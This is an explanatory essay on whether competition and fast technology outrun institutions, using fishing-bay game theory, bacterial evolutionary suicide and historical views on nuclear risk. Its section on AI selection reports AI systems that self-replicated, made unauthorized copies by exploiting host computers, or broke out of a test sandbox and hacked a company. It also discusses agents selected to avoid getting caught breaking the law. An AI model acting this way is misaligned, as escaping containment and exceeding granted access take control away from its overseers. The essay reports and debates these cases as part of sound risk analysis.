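# Existential risk when technology grows faster than the institutions that govern it

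## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers attribute much of existential risk to technology growing faster than the institutions that govern it. They argue that competition rewards people, companies and states for short-sighted behaviour, that technology increases the damage this behaviour can do, and that laws and treaties change too slowly to restrain it. Versions of this argument go back to the first months of the atomic age. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn (2024) puts it in evolutionary terms in *The Darwinian Trap*.

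For example, suppose a village fishes a bay where the fish can replace 100 tonnes of catch a year. The village lets anyone fish as much as they like, which is harmless while its ten crews use hand nets, because each can land at most 8 tonnes a year. Then the crews buy motor trawlers that can land 80 tonnes each. The skippers are no greedier than before and the rule hasn't changed, but the fleet can now catch 800 tonnes a year, and within a few seasons the fish are gone. The trawlers also make it riskier to fish less. Someone with a hand net who went home early lost only an afternoon's catch, but a skipper who does so while owing the bank for a trawler may lose the boat, and the likeliest buyer is a neighbour who kept fishing.

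Written as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selection favours short-sighted behaviour: competitors who sacrifice the future to the present tend to outlast those who do not, and others copy them.
2. Technology raises the harm that the same short-sighted behaviour can do (the scaling claim).
3. Technology also strengthens the selection that produces the behaviour (the intensification claim).
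4. Institutions adapt more slowly than technology.
5. Therefore existential risk rises, unless something changes.

The argument has a gap just before its conclusion. A fished-out bay is a disaster for one village, but its people can still move to another bay or take up another trade. Short-sighted behaviour threatens humanity as a whole only if the harm reaches everyone and lasts so long that nobody recovers. The argument concludes only that the risk rises, which is a weaker claim than that catastrophe is certain, and some of its proponents claim more than their premises support.

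### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it more broadly to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth. A virus that killed everyone or a permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom excluded both because humanity could eventually recover.

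Natural selection needs variation (members of a population differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and differences in success (some variants leave more descendants than others). In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Rönn gives the example of mice hunted by birds of prey. The birds eat the mice they can see, the camouflaged mice live to breed, and over generations the population changes colour.

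A Darwinian dynamic is any process with the same three features, whether the variants are organisms, firms, states or practices. In the bay, the variants are ways of fishing. Success means staying solvent, and inheritance is imitation, as when a young skipper copies the methods of the richest one. Much of the argument depends on whether imitation is faithful enough for the biology to carry over, which is an open question. If it does carry over, selection in the bay acts only on present success, so a practice that is profitable this season can spread even if it ruins everyone in ten seasons (biologists call the extreme case evolutionary suicide). A "Darwinian demon" is Rönn's name for a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted behaviour with harmful results overall.

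An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Rönn's book opens with the lead-mining town of Picher, Oklahoma, which boomed in the early twentieth century while toxic waste from the mines piled up beside it. The owners took the profits, while the townspeople breathed the dust and their children played on the piles. The authorities eventually closed the town.

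A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. In an example with invented earnings, two of the skippers earn 10 each if both hold back. If only one overfishes, that skipper earns 14 and the other earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 5. Overfishing pays better whatever the other skipper does (14 against 10, or 5 against 3), so both overfish and earn 5 each when they could have earned 10. Both overfishing is the game's only Nash equilibrium. With many players, the same structure makes a multipolar trap, in which each competitor must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those who do.

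The equilibrium and the Darwinian dynamic can each empty the bay separately. The equilibrium assumes that skippers work out what is most profitable. Under the Darwinian dynamic, the bay can empty even if skippers never calculate anything, as long as those who happen to hold back go bankrupt.

An institution here is any standing arrangement that constrains behaviour, whether a law, a regulator, a treaty or a norm. Rönn's example of a law is the Baltic Sea fishing quota, which he says works because a state can fine or imprison those who exceed it. The ban on biological weapons is a treaty, and the show's host, Jim Rutt, notes that the Russians cheated on it massively during the Cold War. As an example of a norm, Rutt recalls that when he entered business in 1975, his colleagues would refuse to do certain things even when they were profitable. He thinks that restraint had largely gone by the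 1990s. His memory alone is weak evidence, but it suggests that institutions can decay as well as lag behind technology, a possibility the premises leave out.

The skippers' game shows what an institution has to do. Suppose the village fines every overfisher 6 and always collects the fine. If a skipper's neighbour holds back, the skipper now earns 8 by overfishing and 10 by holding back. If the neighbour overfishes, the skipper earns −1 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, which removes the trap.

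### Two claims about technology

The scaling claim and the intensification claim are easy to confuse because a trawler has both effects at once. To separate them in the same game, each row below changes the original earnings in only one way, before any fine.

| | Both hold back | One overfishes (overfisher / other) | Both overfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gear | 10 each | 14 / 3 | 5 each |
| Scaling only | 10 each | 14 / −1 | 1 each |
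| Intensification only | 10 each | 20 / −3 | 5 each |

With scaling only, overfishing destroys more, so two skippers who both overfish are left with 1 each instead of 5. But a skipper still gains only 4 by overfishing if the neighbour shows restraint, and 2 if the neighbour also overfishes, so the old fine of 6 still deters overfishing.

Intensification alone does no more harm to the bay than the original gear did. The two skippers' joint earnings are still 17 when one overfishes and 10 when both do, but they are divided differently. Overfishing now gives a skipper an advantage of 10 if the neighbour shows restraint and 8 if the neighbour also overfishes, so a fine of 6 deters nobody. The village's institution has stopped working even though the village has not changed its rules or relaxed enforcement.

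Scaling makes a failure of restraint more harmful where restraint is missing or unreliable, while intensification can defeat restraint that used to hold. Without the intensification claim, the conclusion that existential risk rises could still hold, provided the institutions were inadequate to begin with. But the argument would lose one explanation of why adequate institutions become inadequate, and with it some of the reason to think that catching up once would not be enough.

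Technology can also enlarge harm when selection plays no part. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that deeper scientific understanding gives ordinary individuals and small groups more power to do good and harm. His examples of the danger are a lone killer and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s looked for weapons to kill nearly everyone. That danger can grow without anyone outcompeting anyone else.

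Beauty filters on social media are nearly the reverse case. Retouching a photograph used to take skill, as Rönn points out, and now takes a click, so an influencer who posts an unretouched face loses the audience to those who retouch theirs. Rönn links the filters to worse mental health among young women, which is a real harm if he is right. But the harm is spread across millions of pictures. The filters have mainly increased the pressure to retouch, and no single picture does much more damage than a retouched one did before.

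### Where the argument comes from

The American, British and Canadian leaders conceded in November 1945 that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons was possible (Hansard, 1945, under 15 November). On 28 November, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that the bomb would certainly soon become both much more destructive and much cheaper, and that he expected a far more violent weapon based on fusing hydrogen (Hansard, 1945). He then asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must bring about its own destruction.

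Russell had no faith in "paper prohibitions", as he called them. He said that nobody could enforce them and that a state seriously thinking of war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. This is like the village example, where the fine is 6 and the temptation is 10. He also doubted that the United Nations could hold the bombs in trust, since it was not strong enough to fight a great power. Viscount Maugham, a lawyer who spoke next, agreed that a pact on its own would probably be worthless, but he thought that trustees with a stock of bombs for reprisal could keep the peace for a very long time. He pointed out that some treaties had lasted fifty or even a hundred years without such a threat. Russell's speech contains the scaling claim and a strong form of the claim about institutions. He makes no evolutionary argument, and in his account states break treaties because they calculate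 that it is in their interest.

Ten years later, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) explained in *Can we survive technology?* how local harm becomes global. He observed that faster machinery had mostly extended the area that human undertakings covered rather than shortening them, because human reaction times and habits set how long they took. Industrial societies had absorbed the resulting tensions by expanding into new territory and merging into larger political units. In the bay example, the fleet had always been able to sail to the next bay. He regarded this room to expand as the safety factor of the whole industrial revolution, but the earth's finite size brings that expansion to an end. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be adequate military units. He therefore attributed the crisis to a world that was "undersized and underorganized",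 rather than to accidents or human errors.

Later in the essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with a blogger's comments, von Neumann turns to prohibition. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any ban puts a "competitive premium on infringement", and that an authority able to enforce one worldwide could exist only if the international problem had already been solved. This is as near as he came to saying that competition selects for the dangerous choice. Some of his forecasts have aged badly, such as that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale, but his argument about reach doesn't depend on them. He ended by asking whether humanity could make the required adjustments fast enough, and his most hopeful answer was that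 the species had come through similar tests before. That is weak comfort, because only a species that had survived such tests could look back on them.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks on civilizational collapse, put the idea as a formula. Civilization Emerging's undated page *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* gives it as "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." The formula existed by the beginning of 2019, when Prljic (2019), in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*, recommended a three-part podcast on it to an online forum.

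Schmachtenberger argues in an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers that a win-lose game has a narrow measure of winning, and that anything the measure leaves out, such as the loser's injuries, a polluted river or lies told for advantage, becomes an externality. Such games have always done harm. He says catapults and weaponized drones differ mainly in power, but if that power keeps multiplying, the harm eventually exceeds what the playing field can withstand. At that point, he says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, the change in magnitude becomes a change in kind.

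As written, the formula expresses the scaling claim. It multiplies rivalry by technology, so the product grows without limit if technology keeps growing, even if rivalry never changes. Intensification would require rivalry to depend on technology. Schmachtenberger comes closer to this when he describes groups growing from tribes to nation states to trading blocs to compete with larger opponents, with larger weapons and better means of extraction, but the formula does not include this dependence.

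He also claims more than the four premises support. He says that any civilization that leaves the problem unsolved will "inexorably" end itself. That would require the harmful capacity to keep growing and every defence and agreement to eventually fail, which he asserts without deriving. Besides rivalry, he names a second source of existential risk, the fragility of a built world that can neither organize nor repair itself and that wears down the living systems it depends on.

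Rönn came to the subject from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on catastrophic risks, where he worked before co-founding a carbon-accounting company. He knew the terms "multipolar trap" and "Moloch", the second of which Scott Alexander had popularized in an essay, but he told The Jim Rutt Show that he wanted a more descriptive name that stressed the problem's origin in natural selection and evolutionary game theory. He added that he would probably choose "Moloch" if he were writing the book today, since he saw no use in having several names for one idea. By his own account, then, only the emphasis is new. His publisher's summary also repeats the scaling claim, that the consequences will grow in magnitude as technology's power accelerates.

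The emphasis is meant to counter the habit of blaming disasters on bad people. Rönn says that the executives who started the mines at Picher were not evil and meant no harm. A chief executive who puts safety ahead of revenue answers to a board, which answers to investors, who answer to investors of their own, and someone in that chain replaces the executive. If that is how it works, better executives would not have saved Picher unless the rules had also changed. An economist could say much the same about incentives without mentioning evolution. The argument is distinctly evolutionary only if restraint disappears even among people who never respond to the incentive, because the firms and states that practise restraint fail and the others survive and are copied.

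## How selection favours short-sighted behaviour

Selection depends only on the results a behaviour has had so far, so a way of fishing that will ruin the bay can still spread through the fleet. Until the bay is ruined, it spreads just as fast as a harmless method that pays equally well.

### The replicator equation

Game theorists describe this process with the replicator equation. Let x be the share of skippers in the bay who overfish, and suppose that each way of fishing spreads at a rate equal to what it currently earns. Then

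dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff to overfishing − payoff to keeping the quota)

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all the skippers fish alike, because there is then no variation for selection to act on, and it is largest when the fleet is evenly split. The difference in payoffs determines whether the share rises or falls.

With simpler payoffs than before, each skipper earns 3 if all keep the quota and 1 if all overfish. An overfisher among quota-keepers earns 4, and a quota-keeper among overfishers earns 0. If skippers meet at random, an overfisher earns 4(1 − x) + 1x = 4 − 3x on average, while a quota-keeper earns 3(1 − x) + 0x = 3 − 3x. The difference is 1 for every x, so the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x).

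The average payoff across the fleet is 3 − 2x, where x is the share of skippers who overfish. If one skipper in a hundred overfishes at the start, the average is 2.98. It falls to 2 after 4.6 units of time, when half the fleet overfishes, and to 1.02 after 9.2 units, when 99% do. Overfishers always earn 1 more than quota-keepers, yet they end up with about a third of what everyone earned before overfishing spread.

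A loss that falls equally on everyone doesn't change the difference in payoff between overfishing and restraint. Suppose the shrinking stock lowers every skipper's payoff by 2, so that the payoffs 3, 4, 0 and 1 become 1, 2, −2 and −1. Overfishing still earns 1 more than restraint, so it spreads as fast as before. But the average payoff is now 1 − 2x, where x is the share of skippers who overfish, and this is negative once more than half the fleet overfishes. If a negative payoff means that skippers leave the trade faster than new ones join, the fleet shrinks towards nothing while the share of overfishers continues to rise. This is a simple model of evolutionary suicide, the extinction of a population caused by the spread of a trait that selection favours within it.

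The outcome is different when the loss falls only on the reckless. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study lineages whose members each choose one of two actions. The state of the environment, which is the same for everyone, then determines which action succeeds. Members who chose that action each leave the same number of offspring, and the rest leave none. Suppose one state occurs in 90% of generations. A lineage whose members all bet on that state outgrows every more cautious lineage when it occurs, but dies out the first time the other state occurs. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. Lo and Zhao show that long-run growth is highest for a lineage that divides its members between the two actions in proportion to the odds, here 90 to 10.

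Selection can therefore remove short-sighted behaviour after it has done harm, but only if someone prudent survives to take over. This doesn't happen in the bay, where the fishers who keep to their quotas lose their fish along with everyone else. Human extinction would be the extreme case, because it would leave no cautious group to take over.

### Evolutionary suicide in models, flasks and the wild

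The ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams found evolutionary suicide in mathematical models of predators and prey, as Rönn recounts in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In the models, prey evolve to evade predators better, but this leaves them less time to eat or breed. Selection can push this so far that the prey die out, followed by the predators that depend on them. This presumably happens only if the predators remain dangerous as the prey grow scarce. If the predators starved first, selection would stop favouring evasion and the prey could recover.

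The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather into a fruiting body, in which a small minority turn into spores and the rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. Some mutants are cheaters, which, as *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains, make few spores when they starve on their own but proportionally more than the cooperators do in a mixed group. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly shown cheaters becoming more common at the cooperators' expense, and in some cases the whole population crashed or went extinct. The replicator equation would lead one to expect this, because cheaters displace the cooperators on whom their advantage depends. Rönn describes extinction as the eventual fate of colonies in which such freeriders evolve, but it happened in only some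 of the experiments.

Populations of the same species can also destroy each other without any cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, collected nine strains from distant places, all competent at making spores, and starved them together in every possible pair. In most pairs, at least one strain was strongly antagonistic to the other. In a majority, the antagonism ran both ways and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to zero. This mutual destruction didn't require a selfish trait to spread within a population, so it is more like a war between states than like firms in one industry cutting corners.

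Rönn also cites bacteria that cause their own demise by changing the pH of their surroundings. *Pseudomonas veronii* prefers a low pH but makes its medium more alkaline. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that some populations changed the pH so drastically that they went extinct. Adding a buffer, which resists changes in pH, saved them. The final pH was often only slightly different with the buffer, but the change came later. The experiment tracked a single species and did not put a strain that altered the medium strongly in competition with one that altered it less. It therefore shows that a population can poison itself without competition, but not that selection favours self-poisoning.

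A self-destructive population can also recover. Cornejo, Rozen and colleagues (2008), in *Oscillations in continuous culture populations of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, grew a bacterium that causes pneumonia in vessels with a continuous supply of fresh medium. The population repeatedly died off and recovered, and its density changed by a factor of up to 100,000.

None of these works estimates how often populations destroy themselves in the wild. Rönn adds the examples of viruses that kill their hosts too quickly to spread and algal blooms that exhaust their nutrients, but notes that such examples affect only one species. The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey (Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). That suggests such extinctions are uncommon, although a population that destroyed itself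 long ago may have left no trace. Rönn concedes that if life is diverse enough, it will be difficult for a self-destructive mutant to kill everything.

His largest example is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, when cyanobacteria released a gas that was poisonous to many other organisms. The cyanobacteria survived, so this is an example of an enormous externality, not of a population destroying itself. Taken together, the evidence shows that selection can drive a population to extinction, at least in a flask. A flask has no neighbouring population that could recolonize it, and humanity is in a similar position to the extent that a disaster reaches everywhere at once.

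### Whether firms, states and practices evolve

The replicator equation can describe imitation as well as births and deaths. Suppose that skippers occasionally compare earnings with a randomly chosen colleague, and copy a colleague who earns more with a probability proportional to the gap. Quota-keepers meet overfishers at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and multiplying this rate by the probability of copying gives the replicator equation. This holds only if skippers judge by present earnings and copy the practice that actually produced them, since skippers who compared ten-year results might copy someone else.

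| Population | What varies | What later versions inherit | What counts as reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Genes | Copied DNA | Cell division |
| Practices | Ways of fishing, lending or advertising | The method, through imitation and training | Another person or firm adopts the method |
| Firms | Products, routines and strategies | Staff, manuals and habits that persist, or rivals' copies of them | Growth, new branches or spin-offs |
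| States | Laws, armies and institutions | Officials and laws that carry over, or neighbours' copies of them | Growth and conquest, and occasionally a split into new states |

Evolution comes in degrees, according to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. His "Darwinian spaces" place a population along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members pass on their traits, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small changes in success. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, applies this framework to technology and society, and counts empires and human societies as marginal cases because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. There are only about 200 states, few of them disappear, and a lucky harvest or general can matter more than anything a state would pass on. An arms race between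 two states is easier to explain by calculation, as Russell did, than by selection.

Firms are a better fit, but still a loose one. A cell with a nucleus makes at most about one copying error per ten billion base pairs in each generation, while a company copying a rival may have to rely on rumours and an annual report. Companies also borrow from competitors all the time, and Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when innovations cross lineages so freely. That seems right if firms are the evolving units. But the same borrowing lets a profitable practice spread through an industry much faster than it could if only the original firm's offshoots inherited it. The Darwinian version of the argument is therefore strongest for practices, in industries where many competitors watch one another's results closely.

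### Hendrycks on AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the system has intentions.

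For the first premise, he checks whether AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. They vary, because many developers adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some propagate more than others, because customers adopt them and competitors imitate them. He thinks web browsers have already gone through something similar. Internet Explorer lost its users even though Microsoft had tied them to it, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

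Resemblance between versions is all the inheritance Hendrycks needs, and he supports this with the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes. If z is the trait and w is the number of successors an individual leaves, then

(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is the average change in the trait between an individual and its successors, weighted by the number of successors. The equation has no term for genes.

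Hendrycks supports the second premise mostly with an example about constraints. One company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so on average it performs better and more companies copy it. Because AI generations could be very short, changes that take a species thousands of years might take a year or less. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, since less careful developers will build systems that outcompete its altruistic ones. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and with it the selection.

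### The objection from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and they kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. This satisfies all three conditions and produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces.

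An evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as agents with foresight direct more of it. Designers can act on both terms of the Price equation, because they alter successors directly and decide which systems get successors. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of successors matters more. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated but don't equate that with being safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time would be a grave danger.

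Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition does not necessarily take the choice away from people, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies and states competed. Airlines advertise their safety records, and a lapse can be ruinous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

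These cases are good evidence that competition need not erode safety, but the passengers who choose an airline are also the people who die in its crashes, whereas the customers for Picher's lead did not have to breathe the dust. When the harm falls on outsiders, customers have much less reason to select against it, and something else has to give the seller a reason to prevent it. Boudry and Friederich attribute the good outcomes partly to regulation and liability law. Their objection therefore implies that the effect of selection depends on institutions, and it is less reassuring if those institutions fall behind.

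### Replies and rejoinders

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have defended the evolutionary worry without claiming that blind selection of AI systems is already under way. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry quotes several of their objections to the comparison with dogs. They write that when anyone can easily copy and modify a model, the situation is more like ecology than animal breeding. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a downstream platform may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters.

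Boudry answers that although thousands of independent breeders created the dog breeds, each of them made choices. A system bred to be addictive may do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from human intentions such as making a profit. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose conclusion concerns AI systems with selfish traits of their own, but a much weaker one to Rönn. Tobacco companies were good at predicting what would sell, and competition rewarded them for it. For the wider argument, it hardly matters whether a harmful product came from blind variation or deliberate planning.

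Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by looks and temperament with no knowledge of genetics. That is true, but breeders could tolerate an occasional vicious dog, so the comparison is less reassuring if a single AI failure could be catastrophic.

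Müller and colleagues also cite AI systems that have replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others that made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They say these abilities did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry objects that a deployed language model gains no evolutionary advantage from deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. A reader of his essay responded with an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident counts against any claim that people have AI systems fully under control, but it doesn't establish Darwinian evolution, which would require copies that differ, pass on their differences and outcompete one another over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable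 AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable test of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Without such a test, the same system can be described as either nearly feral or thoroughly domesticated.

Lo and Zhao raise a different problem, which applies even if foresighted agents stay in charge. In their model of directed evolution, an agent generates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. This process adapts faster than blind selection if learning is effective enough. But if the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only leads the agent to that behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on real outcomes can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. The model is about AI, but much the same problem arises when a board promotes managers for quarterly profit,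 because it deliberately selects on a measure that favours short-sighted behaviour.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the biological language altogether. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people who engineer a system are responsible for it in a way that nobody is for true evolution. Her point is a useful check on Rönn's habit of looking past individuals to the pressures on them. Even if a board would have replaced an executive who put safety first, its members chose what to reward.

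### Selection that builds restraint

Selection can also produce restraint, so the premise that it favours short-sighted behaviour is too broad. *The Limits of Our Explanation* reports that when researchers exposed cooperators of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* to continuous exploitation by cheaters, a strain of cooperators evolved that polices the cheaters. Nobody knows exactly how, though the policing may involve a substance that inhibits them. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the cooperators make cyanide, which the cheaters lack the enzyme to break down. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators that have evolved separately can also resist a cheater that arose elsewhere. A mutation that benefits cheaters in one population may therefore fail in another.

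Rönn agrees that selection can favour cooperation. He calls a selection pressure that fosters mutually beneficial cooperation a "Darwinian angel", and he credits such pressures with every major step from molecules to societies, each of which required groups to suppress their selfish members. The disagreement is over how reliably selection favours restraint. The policing strain could evolve only because the cooperators survived the exploitation long enough for a useful variant to appear and spread. Some populations of the same species crashed instead. Restraint can develop by trial and error only if the errors leave survivors, so the bacterial evidence is more encouraging about overfishing in one bay among many than about a single global disaster.

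### Present selection or an evolved mind

People may be short-sighted because selection is removing far-sighted competitors today, or because past selection gave humans a psychology that discounts the future. Rönn's argument draws on both explanations, which have different implications. If present selection is the cause, short-sightedness should be worst where competitors fail often and others quickly copy the survivors, while a company with a secure monopoly should be able to plan for decades. If evolved psychology is the cause, that company should be impatient too.

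Evolved psychology can't easily explain rapid changes in behaviour. The loss of restraint that Jim Rutt remembers in business took about twenty years, too short a time for human genes to change appreciably. Boudry and Friederich add that natural selection on humans has weakened since the industrial revolution, as infant mortality and birth rates have fallen. An inherited tendency would therefore stay nearly constant, so it might explain why people are short-sighted but not why they would become more so. Rutt's account, if accurate, is equally consistent with restrained managers losing their jobs to less restrained ones and with the same managers responding to new incentives. To tell which happened, a historian would have to follow individual managers and see whether they changed their conduct or left.

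The argument also needs more direct evidence of an inherited bias. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that philosophers of science generally regard evolutionary psychology as a progressive research programme, despite substantial criticism. But evolutionary psychology explains cooperation and altruism as well as selfishness, so the fact that our minds evolved doesn't by itself predict short-sightedness.

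The two explanations can also work together. Shareholders who dislike waiting sell after a bad quarter, and a company that invests for the long term then finds it harder to raise money than a rival that does not. The shareholders' old impatience creates the selection pressure, and present competition determines which companies survive it, so even a company run entirely by patient people would be under pressure to act impatiently.

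## How technology enlarges the harm from one decision

When technology makes a short-sighted act more harmful, the people who do it may suffer more too, which could be enough to stop them. In a simple model of when this would happen, an act gives the person who does it a benefit b and causes total harm kc, which falls equally on N people, including that person. Here c is the harm the act causes with the original technology and k is technological power, so doubling k doubles the harm but leaves the benefit unchanged. The table shows the case where one person acts in a community of 100, with b and c both equal to 1.

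| Technological power (k) | Total harm | Doer ends up with | Each abstainer ends up with | Doer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A purely self-interested person acts when the gain, b, exceeds their own share of the harm, kc/N. Suppose b = 1, c = 1 and N = 100. At k = 50, the act does 50 units of harm, but the person still goes ahead because their share is only 0.5. At k = 200, their share is 2, so they don't act. The decision changes at k = 100, where their share equals the gain.

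Selection has no such stopping point because a loss shared equally leaves the doer's lead unchanged, as with the shrinking fish stock. At k = 200, a single act leaves the doer with a net loss of 1 and everyone else with a loss of 2, so people who copy whoever is doing better will copy the doer. If the act spreads to all 100 people, each gains 1 and loses 200.

At moderate levels of power, selfish calculation is enough to produce the growing harm, so the scaling claim does not depend on the evolutionary premise. The premise matters most at the very high levels that could threaten humanity, because a selfish person who saw the danger clearly would stop. At those levels, the harm continues only if people copy whatever brings good results now or misjudge the danger.

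The model treats the harm as certain and immediate. Suppose instead that the act does no harm 999 times in 1,000 and 1,000 times the usual harm once. Someone who knows the odds and cares only about averages behaves as before. But nearly everyone who acts ends up 1 ahead, so people who copy success have no warning until the disaster comes.

Technological power is a single number here, but in practice it can grow in several ways. Technology can make an act more destructive, reduce the money and skill it requires, enable more people to carry it out, or make the harm spread further and last longer.

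### More destruction per act

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a 1954 American thermonuclear test that scientists expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its materials would not add to the yield. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the model's terms, k for a single decision had risen about a thousandfold in the nine years since Hiroshima, and the people who made the decision had underestimated the yield by a factor of 2.5.

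Greater destructive capacity doesn't always mean more deaths, though. According to the Dupuy Institute, Colonel Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues devised a Theoretical Lethality Index for a 1964 study to compare weapons with one another, and an operational version to compare them across history. Theoretical killing capacity rose geometrically, yet daily casualty rates fell. According to the institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality*, soldiers spread out as weapons became deadlier, which more than offset the increase in firepower.

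These figures are evidence against a crude version of the scaling claim, that harm rises along with capacity. They are weaker evidence about how many people wars kill, because a daily rate among soldiers leaves out the size of the armies, the length of the war and civilian deaths.

Armies also had time to adjust. Ropp, in *Effect of Increased Weapon Lethality on the Conduct of War*, calls the pace at which deadlier weapons affected the general conduct of war "almost glacial". Dispersion works only if there is room to spread out and enough people survive the first encounters with a weapon to learn from them. An infantry company can put fifty metres between its men, but the inhabitants of a city can't spread out like that without abandoning the city.

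### Less money and skill

How cheap and easy a weapon is to make can matter as much as how destructive it is. Bostrom illustrates this with an invented history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, nuclear weapons need materials that are very difficult and expensive to produce. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had the weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts.

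Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish, but few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear research, but some of the physicists it dismissed would work out the reason. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass, using paid informants, frequent raids and execution on the spot.

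Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. People in this story are no more inclined to violence than people were in the real twentieth century, but they can do more harm.

The more destructive an act is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce something that killed billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

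Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for simple, inexpensive instructions that would let a small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects people to discover some eventually if research continues under existing institutions, but he presents this as an opinion he can't prove. He also notes that the danger depends on existing defenses as well as the laws of nature. A disease that would devastate one population may do little to an immune one, and long-range missiles are less of a threat if an effective shield is in place before they become widespread. But he allows that some recipes might be impossible to defend against, even with preparation.

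### More people able to act

Lower costs also increase the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If each of N capable people has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

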